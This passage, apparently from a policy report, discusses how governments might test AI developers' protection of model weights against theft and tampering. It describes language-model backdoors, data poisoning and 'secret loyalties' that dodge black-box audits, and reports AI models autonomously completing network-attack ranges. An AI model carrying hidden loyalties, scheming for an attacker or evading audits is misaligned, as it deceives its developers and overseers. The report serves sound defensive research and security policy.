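Under a rule that the company must detect any theft within 24 hours, defenders would pass if they noticed a 1 Gbit/s transfer after 20 hours, even though the whole file had been gone for more than 15 hours. They would fail if they noticed a 1 Mbit/s transfer on the third day, when at most 32 GB had left.

A better criterion combines both times with the volume and the rate:

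$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{contain}} < \frac{8V}{r}$$

where V is the volume limit in bytes and r is the rate in bits per second. If the transfer runs at a steady speed, this is the volume criterion in another form. In the invented exercise the two times add up to 16 hours, so the defenders still save the full file and lose the small copy.

The times are still worth recording because they show what the company would have to fix. To protect the 0.5 TB copy, it would have had to raise the alarm 4.9 hours earlier or cut the link within 67 minutes of the actual alarm. Cutting the link sooner with an automatic cut-off might cost less than raising the alarm sooner with better sensors. A slower link would also give the defenders more time.

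The effect of a slower transfer depends on what sets off the alarm. If the alarm responds to the total volume sent, it sounds at 0.45 TB whatever the speed. At 10 Mbit/s, that takes 100 hours, and the defenders would cut the link at hour 106, five hours before the small copy was complete. If the alarm responds to unusually fast traffic, a leak at 10 Mbit/s may never set it off. Organisers therefore can't apply a detection time measured at one speed to another, and should run at least one fast transfer and one slow one.

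A test can also combine timely detection with an access criterion. The time limit would then end when the attacker reads the plaintext. In the log, the team did this on day 9, so the defenders would have had to notice the team at least 6 hours earlier. The defenders had more than eight days to do so but noticed nothing.

### What late detection is worth

Sandia's method gives no credit for detection after the critical detection point. This is right for a usable copy that has already left, because detection can't recover it or stop the thief from using it. The company and its government may still benefit greatly from knowing about the theft.

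A government that knows a rival has the model can plan for its use. It can warn the operators of systems the model might help attack, and it can stop relying on the company's refusals and account bans to deny the rival that capability. Detecting the theft is more useful if it happens before the thief uses the model, and more useful still if the company can tell which model was stolen. A company that knows only that someone was in its network can't tell whether any model was taken.

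Companies often lack the records to determine exactly what intruders took. Mandiant describes intruders who clear logs and disguise changes to files, so that the victim has to assume and disclose the worst case. Kutscher adds that many companies delete their logs after 90 days, while some intrusions last nearly 400. Such a company would have no logs for the first 303 days of a 393-day intrusion. Sophos found firewalls that kept their logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. Organisers can test this ability after the transfer ends by asking the company to work out what the test team took and comparing its answer with the team's records.

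Detection after a theft also protects the next model. Companies replace their best models often, and an intruder who keeps a way in can steal each new one. If a company released a new model every four months, an intruder who stayed for 393 days could steal three. Finding the intruder after the first theft would save the other two if the defenders closed every way back in.

Someone outside the company may be the first to notice a theft. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, an outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. If the defenders miss the theft entirely, organisers can stage such a tip-off near the end of the exercise and measure how long the company takes to find the attacking team and shut it out.

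An alarm that comes too late to prevent one loss can still prevent another. When the defenders in the hypothetical exercise cut the link at hour 16, enough data for a copy at 4 bits per parameter had already left, but 1.28 TB of the full-precision file was still inside. How much loss they prevented depends on how much better the full-precision model is than the compressed one. They would have prevented more if the attacking team had been about to start on a second model.

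Only this last benefit belongs in a pass criterion, and only if the organisers have named the second target and its limit beforehand. They can then judge the two targets separately and find that the company failed to protect the 0.5 TB copy but protected the full file. Warning governments and closing the path should be findings with their own deadlines, such as a set number of hours for notifying the government after the company confirms a theft. If they counted towards a pass, a company could lose its best model and still pass by reporting the loss promptly. Tampering is different, because a company that finds an altered checkpoint before release can still discard it.

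## Credit for partial progress along an attack chain

When the defenders in the invented exercise cut the link, the test team had 36% of the file. A team that never found another company's weights would also have failed to take the full 2 TB, so both companies would pass under a volume criterion set at 2 TB. To distinguish between them, organisers can score how far each attack got along an attack chain, the ordered stages an attacker must complete from first foothold to final goal.

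### Stages that two observers would agree on

The best-known attack chain comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the US defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper describes trained, well-funded adversaries who spend years trying to steal sensitive economic and proprietary information, which fairly describes the people most likely to want model weights. Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?* lists the paper's seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Defenders can stop an attack at any phase.

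The kill chain is a poor fit for a test of weight protection, because its first six phases cover getting a working connection into the network and almost everything after that falls under the seventh, "actions on objectives". The organisers of the invented exercise gave the team its foothold on day 0, so the whole log falls within the seventh phase. A useful chain for weight theft has to divide that phase further.

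MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed scheme called ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods seen in real attacks, grouped by the attacker's goal. Testers can use it to describe precisely what they did, but using a catalogued method does not mean an attacker has made progress. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that some of the techniques are things a user might do on a normal working day.

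The table defines each stage by what the team has or can do, regardless of method, because that is easier to agree on than how to interpret the team's actions. Each stage includes a way to prove that the team has reached it.

| Stage | The team has completed it when | Invented exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foothold | It can run a program on a company machine and see the result | Day 0, granted by the organisers |
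| 2. Administrator credentials | It uses them to make a harmless change that the organisers chose | Day 6 |
| 3. Weights server | It can run a program on a machine that holds the weights | By day 9 |
| 4. Plaintext read | It gives the correct values at positions the organisers picked at random | Day 9 |
| 5. Transfer begun | One numbered piece of the surrogate reaches the outside server intact | Day 9 |
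| 6. Transfer finished | Every piece has arrived | Not reached |
| 7. Copy run outside | The copy answers a set of questions on the team's own machine | Not reached |

The team reached the fifth stage. The log has no entry for reaching the weights server, the stage in the third row, because nobody defined that stage in advance. One observer might date it to day 8, when the team altered a stored checkpoint, while another might object that the checkpoint could have been on a different machine.

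The last two rows depend on the surrogate's size and contents. With a 0.5 TB surrogate, the team would have reached stage six. If the surrogate is random numbers, nobody can complete stage seven, because there is no model to run. The organisers would have to use a published open-weight model instead or drop the stage.

### Four ways to turn the stages into a score

The simplest score is the furthest stage reached, here the fifth. It makes no claim about how far apart the stages are.

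Scoring by the share of stages completed gives the company's attackers 5 out of 7, or 71%. This figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on how finely the organisers divided the chain. If they had added separate stages for 25%, 50% and 75% of the transfer, the attackers would have completed six of ten stages and scored 60% for the same attack.

Weighting the stages replaces this accident with a judgment, but people can reasonably choose different weights. Someone who cares mainly about harm might give no points for the first three stages, 40 for reading the weights, 5 for beginning the transfer, 50 for finishing it and 5 for running the copy. The team would then score 45 out of 100. Someone who wants to reward the attacker's skill might give the seven stages 10, 25, 20, 30, 5, 5 and 5 points, and the team would score 90.

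What a government probably wants to know is how likely the attackers were to finish from where they were. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a team which has completed one stage goes on to complete stage *k*, then

$$P(\text{finish from stage } s) = \prod_{k=s+1}^{7} p_k$$

Suppose company A relies on strong logins, while company B has weak logins but a slow, closely watched outbound link. All the percentages are invented.

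| Stage | Chance of completing it from the stage before, A | Same, B | Chance of finishing once there, A | Same, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Granted | Granted | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Administrator credentials | 5% | 90% | 52% | 2.9% |
| Weights server | 80% | 80% | 65% | 3.6% |
| Plaintext read | 80% | 80% | 81% | 4.5% |
| Transfer begun | 95% | 95% | 86% | 4.8% |
| Transfer finished | 90% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
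| Copy run outside | 95% | 95% | Done | Done |

The two companies are equally safe against an attacker who has just got in. Once the transfer has begun, attackers have completed 5 of the 7 stages at both companies, but the danger is 18 times greater at company A, where they are nearly finished, than at company B, where the link will nearly always stop them.

Anyone using such a table after an exercise should also check it against the result. If the team got past company A's logins, either the team was lucky or the 5% estimate was too low. If the estimate was too low, company A was never as safe as company B.

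The percentages are hard to obtain. A human team attacks a company once, which gives one path through the table and no frequencies. Organisers need to run the same attack many times to estimate the chances from experience.

### The UK institute's 32-step range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can do that because both its attackers and its networks are software. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The AI model under test begins with access to the network but, according to the technology site The Decoder, no credentials. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones and that a run can use up to 100 million tokens. It gives the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, whereas AISI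 describes the final step as full network takeover. Organisers of a weight theft test would have to settle on one definition of the final goal.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

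The average of 22 is misleading on its own. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. In those runs, Mythos Preview got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 usually did. Most of its lead came from the three runs it completed. Ten runs that each stopped at step 22 would have produced the same average with no successes, and that difference would matter a great deal to a company whose weights were at stake.

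AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This time AISI gave exact numbers only for completions and showed the average number of steps in a chart.

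Even ten runs leave a wide margin of error. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version is probably better, but these runs alone are not enough to establish it.

AISI's other results that year show how little a stopping point explains. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. On a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore warned against concluding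 that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had never reached them. (The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.)

By the July report, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. Yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded there in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol may have got a long way into Zero Energy before it failed, but a pass-fail goal gives no credit for that. AISI could count steps on The Last Ones because its designers had planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that neither Zero Energy nor a real company has a deliberately planted route. The commercial evaluator Irregular now uses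 both approaches. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one set of tests built from multi-stage attacks and another that gives the model a checkable goal but no planned path to it.

All these scores measure the attacker. AISI tests different models on the same network, so a higher score means a more capable model. A government testing a developer wants to learn about the network, so it needs to hold the attacker constant. A higher score then means a weaker defence. If only one team attacks one company, reaching "stage five" does not by itself show whether the team was skilled or the company's defences were weak.

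AISI's ranges also omit much of what a developer's test must measure. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. A noisy attack can therefore score 32 even if a real security team would have shut it down at step 3.

AISI's method could still help estimate the missing percentages. A government could build a replica of the company's weight environment, run the same AI attacker against it a few dozen times, and count how often it got from each stage to the next. The attacks would be cheap at Zero Energy's prices, since Help Net Security reports a median of $429 for a successful GPT-6 Astra run. Building a faithful replica would cost far more, and the results would apply only to that attacker and to the parts of the environment that were replicated accurately.

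### Recording what the defenders noticed

MITRE also evaluates security products, which comes closer to measuring a defence. Its staff imitate a known attacker against each product and record what the product detects at each step. The 2025 round had 16 steps, divided into 90 sub-steps. For each sub-step, MITRE records how informative the detection was: a "general" detection flags something suspicious, a "tactic" detection identifies the attacker's purpose, and a "technique" detection identifies the method.

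Separate protection tests check whether the product stops the attack. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says that the 2025 tests measured how early the product did this, for instance whether it stopped the attackers before they could steal credentials. One of the seven tests checked for false alarms.

MITRE publishes all of this without ranking the vendors, but the vendors rank themselves. According to TechSpective (2025), nearly every well-known company claims victory each year on some part of the results, and SecurityWeek found several advertising 100% in particular categories after the 2025 round. Sophos, for example, claims 100% detection but reports on the same page that 86 of its 90 detections reached the most detailed level, so a reader could equally call the result 96%. Forrester reports that Sophos's product was also among those that generated hundreds of alerts.

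A government can use the same kind of record without the scoring. For the invented exercise, the record would list when the team completed each stage and when the defenders noticed. The defenders' column would have only one entry, at the fifth stage, ten hours into the transfer. This is more useful to the company than a score of 5 out of 7 because it shows that nothing between the foothold and the transfer raised an alarm that anyone acted on.

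Organisers also have to record stages that defenders failed to notice separately from stages that nobody tested. According to Sophos, MITRE marks a sub-step "not assessed" if, for example, technical limitations prevented the evaluation. If a defence stops the team at stage two of a mock theft, the next five stages go untested, and organisers should mark those "not assessed" too.

### Starting the team inside the network

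Testers often fill those blanks by starting partway along the chain. Gaining a first foothold may take weeks, so a government that has the team for only a month learns more about how well the weights are protected by granting the foothold and spending the time on the later stages. The invented exercise does this, and so do AISI's ranges.

Neither side should get credit for a stage that the organisers skipped. If the organisers gave the team its initial foothold, it is not evidence of the team's skill or of a weak perimeter. The company may be right that a real attacker would never have got that far, but the exercise did not test its perimeter, so it provides no evidence of that.

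Skipped stages therefore count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. With the foothold removed, the team in the log completed 4 of 6 stages, or 67%. If the surrogate was random numbers, nobody could have completed stage seven, and removing that stage too makes the score 4 of 5, or 80%. The same attack can score 71%, 67% or 80% depending on which stages count, which is a good reason to print the list of stages instead of a percentage.

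Granting a foothold also removes one of the defenders' chances to notice the break-in. In the earlier detection example, they had a 20% chance of noticing at that stage. Without it, their chance of interrupting the theft of a small copy in time falls from 58% to about 48%. The verdict should state the condition, for example "given a foothold on an ordinary employee's laptop, the team began a transfer". The kind of foothold also matters, because an attacker has many more steps to take to reach the weights from a sales department laptop than from an engineer's account.

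After the router error in Zero Energy, AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version, according to Mathur. A developer's test could do the same, with a long, low-budget attempt to get in and a shorter, more intensive attempt from a granted position. Multiplying the two success rates would not reliably give the chance of completing the whole attack, because a team that breaks in by itself may reach a better or worse position than the one organisers would have granted.

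Organisers can also grant the attacking team access partway through a test. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introduce intelligence to your security operations* recommends that defenders who have stopped an attack play out the rest of it to see what would have happened next. If the company catches the team at stage two, the organisers can credit the company with stopping the attack, then give the team administrator credentials and let it continue. They record whatever the team achieves afterwards separately, so the company keeps its credit.

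### Objections to counting stages

Companies A and B already show that stages are unequal, and no weighting will make everyone agree on how unequal they are. It is therefore sensible for organisers to base the verdict on a single stage, chosen beforehand, instead of adding the stages up. Failing a company when the team completes stage four makes access the criterion, while choosing stage six makes it volume. Organisers can still record the whole chain, and the other stages then show how close the call was, much as the nuclear regulator's old "marginal" rating did.

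The complaint that real attackers do not follow the list is harder to answer. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models that met an obstacle often changed method or found another route. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* relays Microsoft's account of a real break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders changed routes after failures and carried out several stages at once. They had customer data seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected. Microsoft advises defenders to assume the stages may overlap.

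An employee who already has permission to read the weights does not need administrator credentials. If that employee steals the file and runs it at home, the theft is complete, but scoring by the share of stages completed gives it only 6 out of 7. The order of the stages can also be wrong, because a thief who takes an encrypted backup now and finds the key next year finishes the transfer before reading anything.

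Defining stages by position instead of method solves part of this, because it then doesn't matter how the team reached the weights server. The rest of the solution is to base the verdict only on positions that every theft must reach. A thief who wants to run the model must at some point have both the data and the ability to read it, wherever that happens. Administrator credentials are optional. Losing them is serious and should be recorded, but a company shouldn't pass merely because the team managed without them. Where a company has several copies, organisers need a chain for each target set.

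A company that knows the stages may try to raise its score rather than protect the weights. Four of the seven stages come before the transfer, so if credit depends on the share of stages, the company could score higher by adding obstacles early than by fixing a fast, unmonitored link at the end. The vendors' use of MITRE's results makes this a realistic concern. Forrester's warning about ordinary-looking techniques also implies that a product can detect every step by raising alarms over normal work.

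Keeping the attack route secret helps, as long as the organisers publish the stages and change the route between exercises. Counting false alarms discourages the company from flagging everything. The choice of stages matters more than either. If the verdict depends on whether the attackers can read the weights in plaintext, the company's easiest way to improve its result may well be to make the weights harder to read, which the government has no reason to object to. If it depends on whether they obtain administrator credentials, the company can improve its score by splitting its administrator account into several lesser ones that together give the same access, leaving the weights as easy to steal as before.

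## Failure when weights or training are tampered with

In the invented exercise, the test team altered a stored checkpoint on day 8, a day before it read any weights. If the team had stopped there, the company would have passed both an access test and a volume test with any limit, despite the altered checkpoint, because the team had not read or taken any weights.

An integrity failure is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, training data, code or checkpoints. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. A test needs the broader definition because the changes testers plant are harmless.

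Banerjee and Aarne divide these attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to spot because the model's benchmark scores fall. Evaluators can detect a political slant, the mildest form of subversion, if they ask enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for the attacker in many situations without a cue. They think current models cannot do this but may soon be able to.

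### Sabotage and theft as separate threats

The NRC sets separate requirements for sabotage and theft because the defences differ. Searching people at the exit may catch a thief carrying plutonium, but it won't stop a saboteur from blowing up a pump. Similarly, a cap on outbound traffic slows the theft of weights but doesn't stop an intruder from overwriting them. An AI company needs both kinds of test, since an attacker may want to steal the weights or alter them.

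A company can't recall a stolen copy of its model weights, but it can replace an altered checkpoint with a clean one if it finds the change early enough. The reverse is true at nuclear sites, where guards can sometimes recover stolen material but nobody can undo a core meltdown. Unlike a wrecked pump, which stops working, a model with a backdoor may keep passing its tests, so the company has to look for the change.

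### Three possible failure lines

Organisers could declare failure at any of three moments:

- the attacker makes the change;
- the change survives the developer's checks;
- the change reaches a released model.

The first criterion is the easiest to score, because the test team knows when it made the change. But it is too strict for training data, much of which developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish text to try to influence a model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. A company can't stop strangers from doing this, so the criterion makes sense only for changes that require access to the company's own systems.

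For the second line, organisers need a list of the company's checks and the date of the last one before release, because a change counts as surviving only if it gets past every check.

The third line is closest to the harm, but organisers have to define "release". A public launch is too late if the company's staff already use the model to write code. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a compromised model could also pass its loyalties to later models through the training data it generates for them. Release should therefore mean the first use outside testing, including use by employees.

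The second and third lines can give different verdicts:

| What happens | Change made | Change survived the checks | Change reached a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company finds the change and restores a clean copy | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No check finds the change, but the company cancels the release for another reason | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The company finds the change but releases the altered copy by mistake | Fail | Pass | Fail |
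| The attacker swaps the weights on the public servers after the last check | Fail | Pass, because no check followed | Fail |

The last row is a good reason to prefer the third line, since a company could otherwise pass by checking early and never again. The drawback is that the company passes by luck in the second row. Organisers can avoid this by ending the exercise with a mock release, in which the company puts a copy into service on test servers and the organisers examine that copy.

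### How little poisoned data it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

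Filters give limited protection against data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, attackers have to supply a thousand times as much. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, they would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, or only 0.00029% of the total. This assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model with 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

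Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested survival directly on three small models. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

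The backdoor survived. Given 32 attempts at each prompt containing the cue, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, took the planted action at least once for 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With a different kind of cue, even the largest model did so for only 10.5%. Without a cue, the models almost never took the action, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary capability tests.

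The 92.7% result required about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. But the largest model still sometimes took the action when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens.

Later training can also remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean training stage deactivated a backdoor planted in the previous stage, in models of three sizes. Both studies used the same public collection of safety examples for their later training. The results may have differed because the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* affected the model's refusals, which safety training addresses directly, while the agents' planted action had little to do with refusals. Organisers should therefore check for a planted behaviour at the end of training, because a behaviour present halfway through may not reach users.

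### How well auditors find planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor could find behaviours planted in 56 models. Allowed ten guesses, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. It also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, which a developer checking a new model would not know.

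The auditor's success depended heavily on which behaviour had been planted, and also on how the model had been trained. Using chat alone, the auditor identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the rate was only about 31%, inferred from the overall average.

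*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a better result with a newer technique, which revealed the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models that qualified for the experiment. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. The technique may therefore do worse on behaviours that appear less often.

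Secret loyalties are hard to find by questioning a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. The main models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations. Five standard methods of questioning found nothing unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of the time.

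Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of the data. When poison made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven samples that the monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. When it made up about 3%, one of the top three was poisoned. But even 3% is about 20,000 times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, so a similar spot check would almost certainly have missed the 250 poisoned documents there.

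IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching a model's weights for statistical oddities works much better on small models than on large ones. Methods developed for image recognition often fail on language, and large language models remain an unsolved problem. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that models develop by themselves when they learn a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Strange behaviour therefore doesn't prove tampering. A company investigating a real incident would have to work out whether anyone had planted a trojan, which the organisers of a test already know.

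### Hashes, signatures and training records

For stored files, comparing hashes is much more reliable than questioning the model, because it reveals even a single changed bit. But it won't detect tampering by an attacker who rewrites both the checkpoint and the recorded hash, and according to the log, the test team had administrator credentials from day 6.

A digital signature protects the record if the company keeps the signing key somewhere else. The company signs the hash with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved that exact file. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the recipient can then verify that nobody tampered with the file in transit.

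A valid signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the company signed it, since poisoned data may already have shaped the weights. The company may also run a different file from the one it signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that developers sign full-precision weights while many users run compressed copies, often made by someone else. Whoever makes the copy can tamper with it and then sign it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular collections of compressed models, and none recorded enough for an outsider to recreate a file exactly and compare it with the published one.

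The main problem was missing information. In a smaller trial, Liu and Tsai recreated exact copies of seven of eight files after supplying settings that the publishers had left out. An AI company that compresses its own models can record those settings, and it should sign the compressed copies too.

While a model is training, its weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The company can hash each checkpoint it saves, but it needs provenance records to explain what happened between checkpoints. These records show the data, code and settings that produced each version. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that collects hashes during a training run and produces a signed record for a verifier to check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a company might save the weights, the data and other details at every step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.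 If the invented company's training took 100,000 steps, saving the weights alone at every step would take 200 petabytes.

A verifier can also rerun part of the training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later research showed that a dishonest trainer can forge a log that passes this check using fewer resources than honest training requires.

Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the data was clean. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) notes that verifying a checkpoint doesn't reveal which data shaped its behaviour. It recommends recording hashes of the datasets in an append-only log before training begins, so that nobody can change the record later. This would expose data swapped after the hashes were recorded, but not data that was already poisoned. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine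 Learning Models* (2025) states that current methods can't efficiently link such data records to the finished model.

### When late detection is still a pass

The principle of timely detection applies to tampering as well as theft, but the deadline is the release of the model instead of the end of a transfer:

$$\text{latest useful discovery} = \text{release date} - \text{time to restore a clean version}$$

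Suppose the invented company plans to release its model on day 30 and needs two days to restore a clean version. It then has until day 28 to find the change that the team made on day 8. Detection within 20 days would be soon enough, even though detection after ten hours was too late to prevent the theft of the 0.5 TB copy.

How long this rollback takes depends on what the attacker changed. If it was only a stored file, the company can replace it with a clean backup within hours. If the company has continued training from the altered checkpoint, it has to go back to the last version it knows to be clean and repeat the training since then. A company that compares hashes daily loses about a day of training plus the time it takes to respond, while one that compares them monthly could lose a month.

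Poisoned data from the start of training is the worst case, because every checkpoint may be affected. Banerjee and Aarne say that restarting the training run would be financially catastrophic. A company might prefer to repair the model, but Reese and colleagues report that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Organisers should therefore pass a company only if it restores a clean version rather than repairing the compromised one.

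After release, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw code the model has already written for customers or recall published weights. Although finding the change after release limits further damage, the company has failed under all three lines if the change was present at the last check.

### Scoring the invented exercise

| Failure line | Verdict | Reason |
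|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes the change | Fail on day 8 | The team altered a stored checkpoint |
| The change survives the checks | Pass on day 11 | A hash comparison revealed it |
| The change reaches a released model | Pass, if the company releases a clean version | The company found the change before release |

The third verdict is conditional because the log records only that the company found the altered checkpoint. Someone still has to discard it and any model trained from it. The log also doesn't show whether the team was unable to change the recorded hash or didn't try.

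The other difficulty is that the team also stole data. The defenders had noticed the transfer and cut the link by day 11, so they knew about an intruder and had good reason to check their files. If that prompted the comparison, an intruder who altered the checkpoint without stealing data might have gone unnoticed until after release. Organisers should run at least one tampering test without a theft, so that the company has to find the change through its routine checks.

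### The proposed government red team

In a June 2026 paper, Banerjee and Aarne call for a government programme to test AI developers for this kind of attack. They cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed weak defences and led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

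The programme would have two separate parts. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into training data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private firms that specialise in machine learning security would be given some access and try to sabotage or subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two because few teams are good at both. But this means nobody tests the whole attack, and the access given to the firms may differ from the access the intelligence teams gain.

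A pilot would start with one or two major companies that volunteer, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the companies.

The organisers of the machine learning exercises would measure the defenders by starting with rounds that strongly favour the attackers, who would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. They would remove these advantages in later rounds to find out what defences a company needs to detect and block an attack. If the defenders lose to attackers with full access but stop those who have only an engineer's account, the government learns roughly how much help an attacker needs to succeed.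 But defenders also learn from earlier rounds, so part of any improvement may come from practice. Banerjee and Aarne do not say which round a company would have to win to pass.

These exercises would use replicas of the company's systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne say they are not confident a replica is realistic enough.

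They are also uncertain how to test poisoned pre-training data, the text used in the first stage of training. Later training might remove the poison, so testers would have to follow it through all of development. If it survived in a real model, the company might have to start again. Experiments by Hu and colleagues, published four months later, suggest a partial solution in which testers poison a small model and put it through the company's own later training. But the backdoors worked better in larger models, so testing a small one could make a company look safer than it is.

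### What a harmless marker can show

Testers can test each kind of check by planting a harmless, marked change. To test hash comparisons, they can alter a few bits of a stored checkpoint. This is a fair substitute for a malicious alteration of the same file, because the hash changes regardless of what the altered bits do. To test data filters, they can add marked documents that a working filter should remove. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies plant such samples to detect tampering with their filters.

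To test audits of the model's behaviour, testers can train a replica to answer a nonsense phrase with a fixed, harmless sentence. This marker is a poor substitute for a subtle change. Lamerton and Roger found that a backdoor with a fixed phrase and response worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 examples to reach 70%. An auditor who finds the fixed response may still miss the loyalty, which has no single phrase or answer to look for.

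Organisers can plant several behaviours that range from obvious to subtle, and include some untouched models to count false alarms. They should report the results for each kind of tampering separately. A company that finds every altered file but only one of four planted behaviours controls its stored checkpoints well but audits its models poorly, and an average would hide this. The testers should plant behaviours only in replicas and delete those replicas afterwards, because they can't be sure that further training would remove the behaviours.

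## Verdicts or findings without a verdict

A government could run the invented exercise, record everything the test team achieved and have the company fix the weaknesses, without declaring a winner. European banks already go through tests that end this way. Under the European Central Bank's handbook for these tests, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'". In April 2026 the NRC decided to stop labelling its mock attacks effective or ineffective. But neither regulator normally uses the result to decide whether a bank or a reactor may keep operating, while a government might well want to use a test of weight protection to decide whether a company may train or release a model.

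### How a threat-led penetration test works

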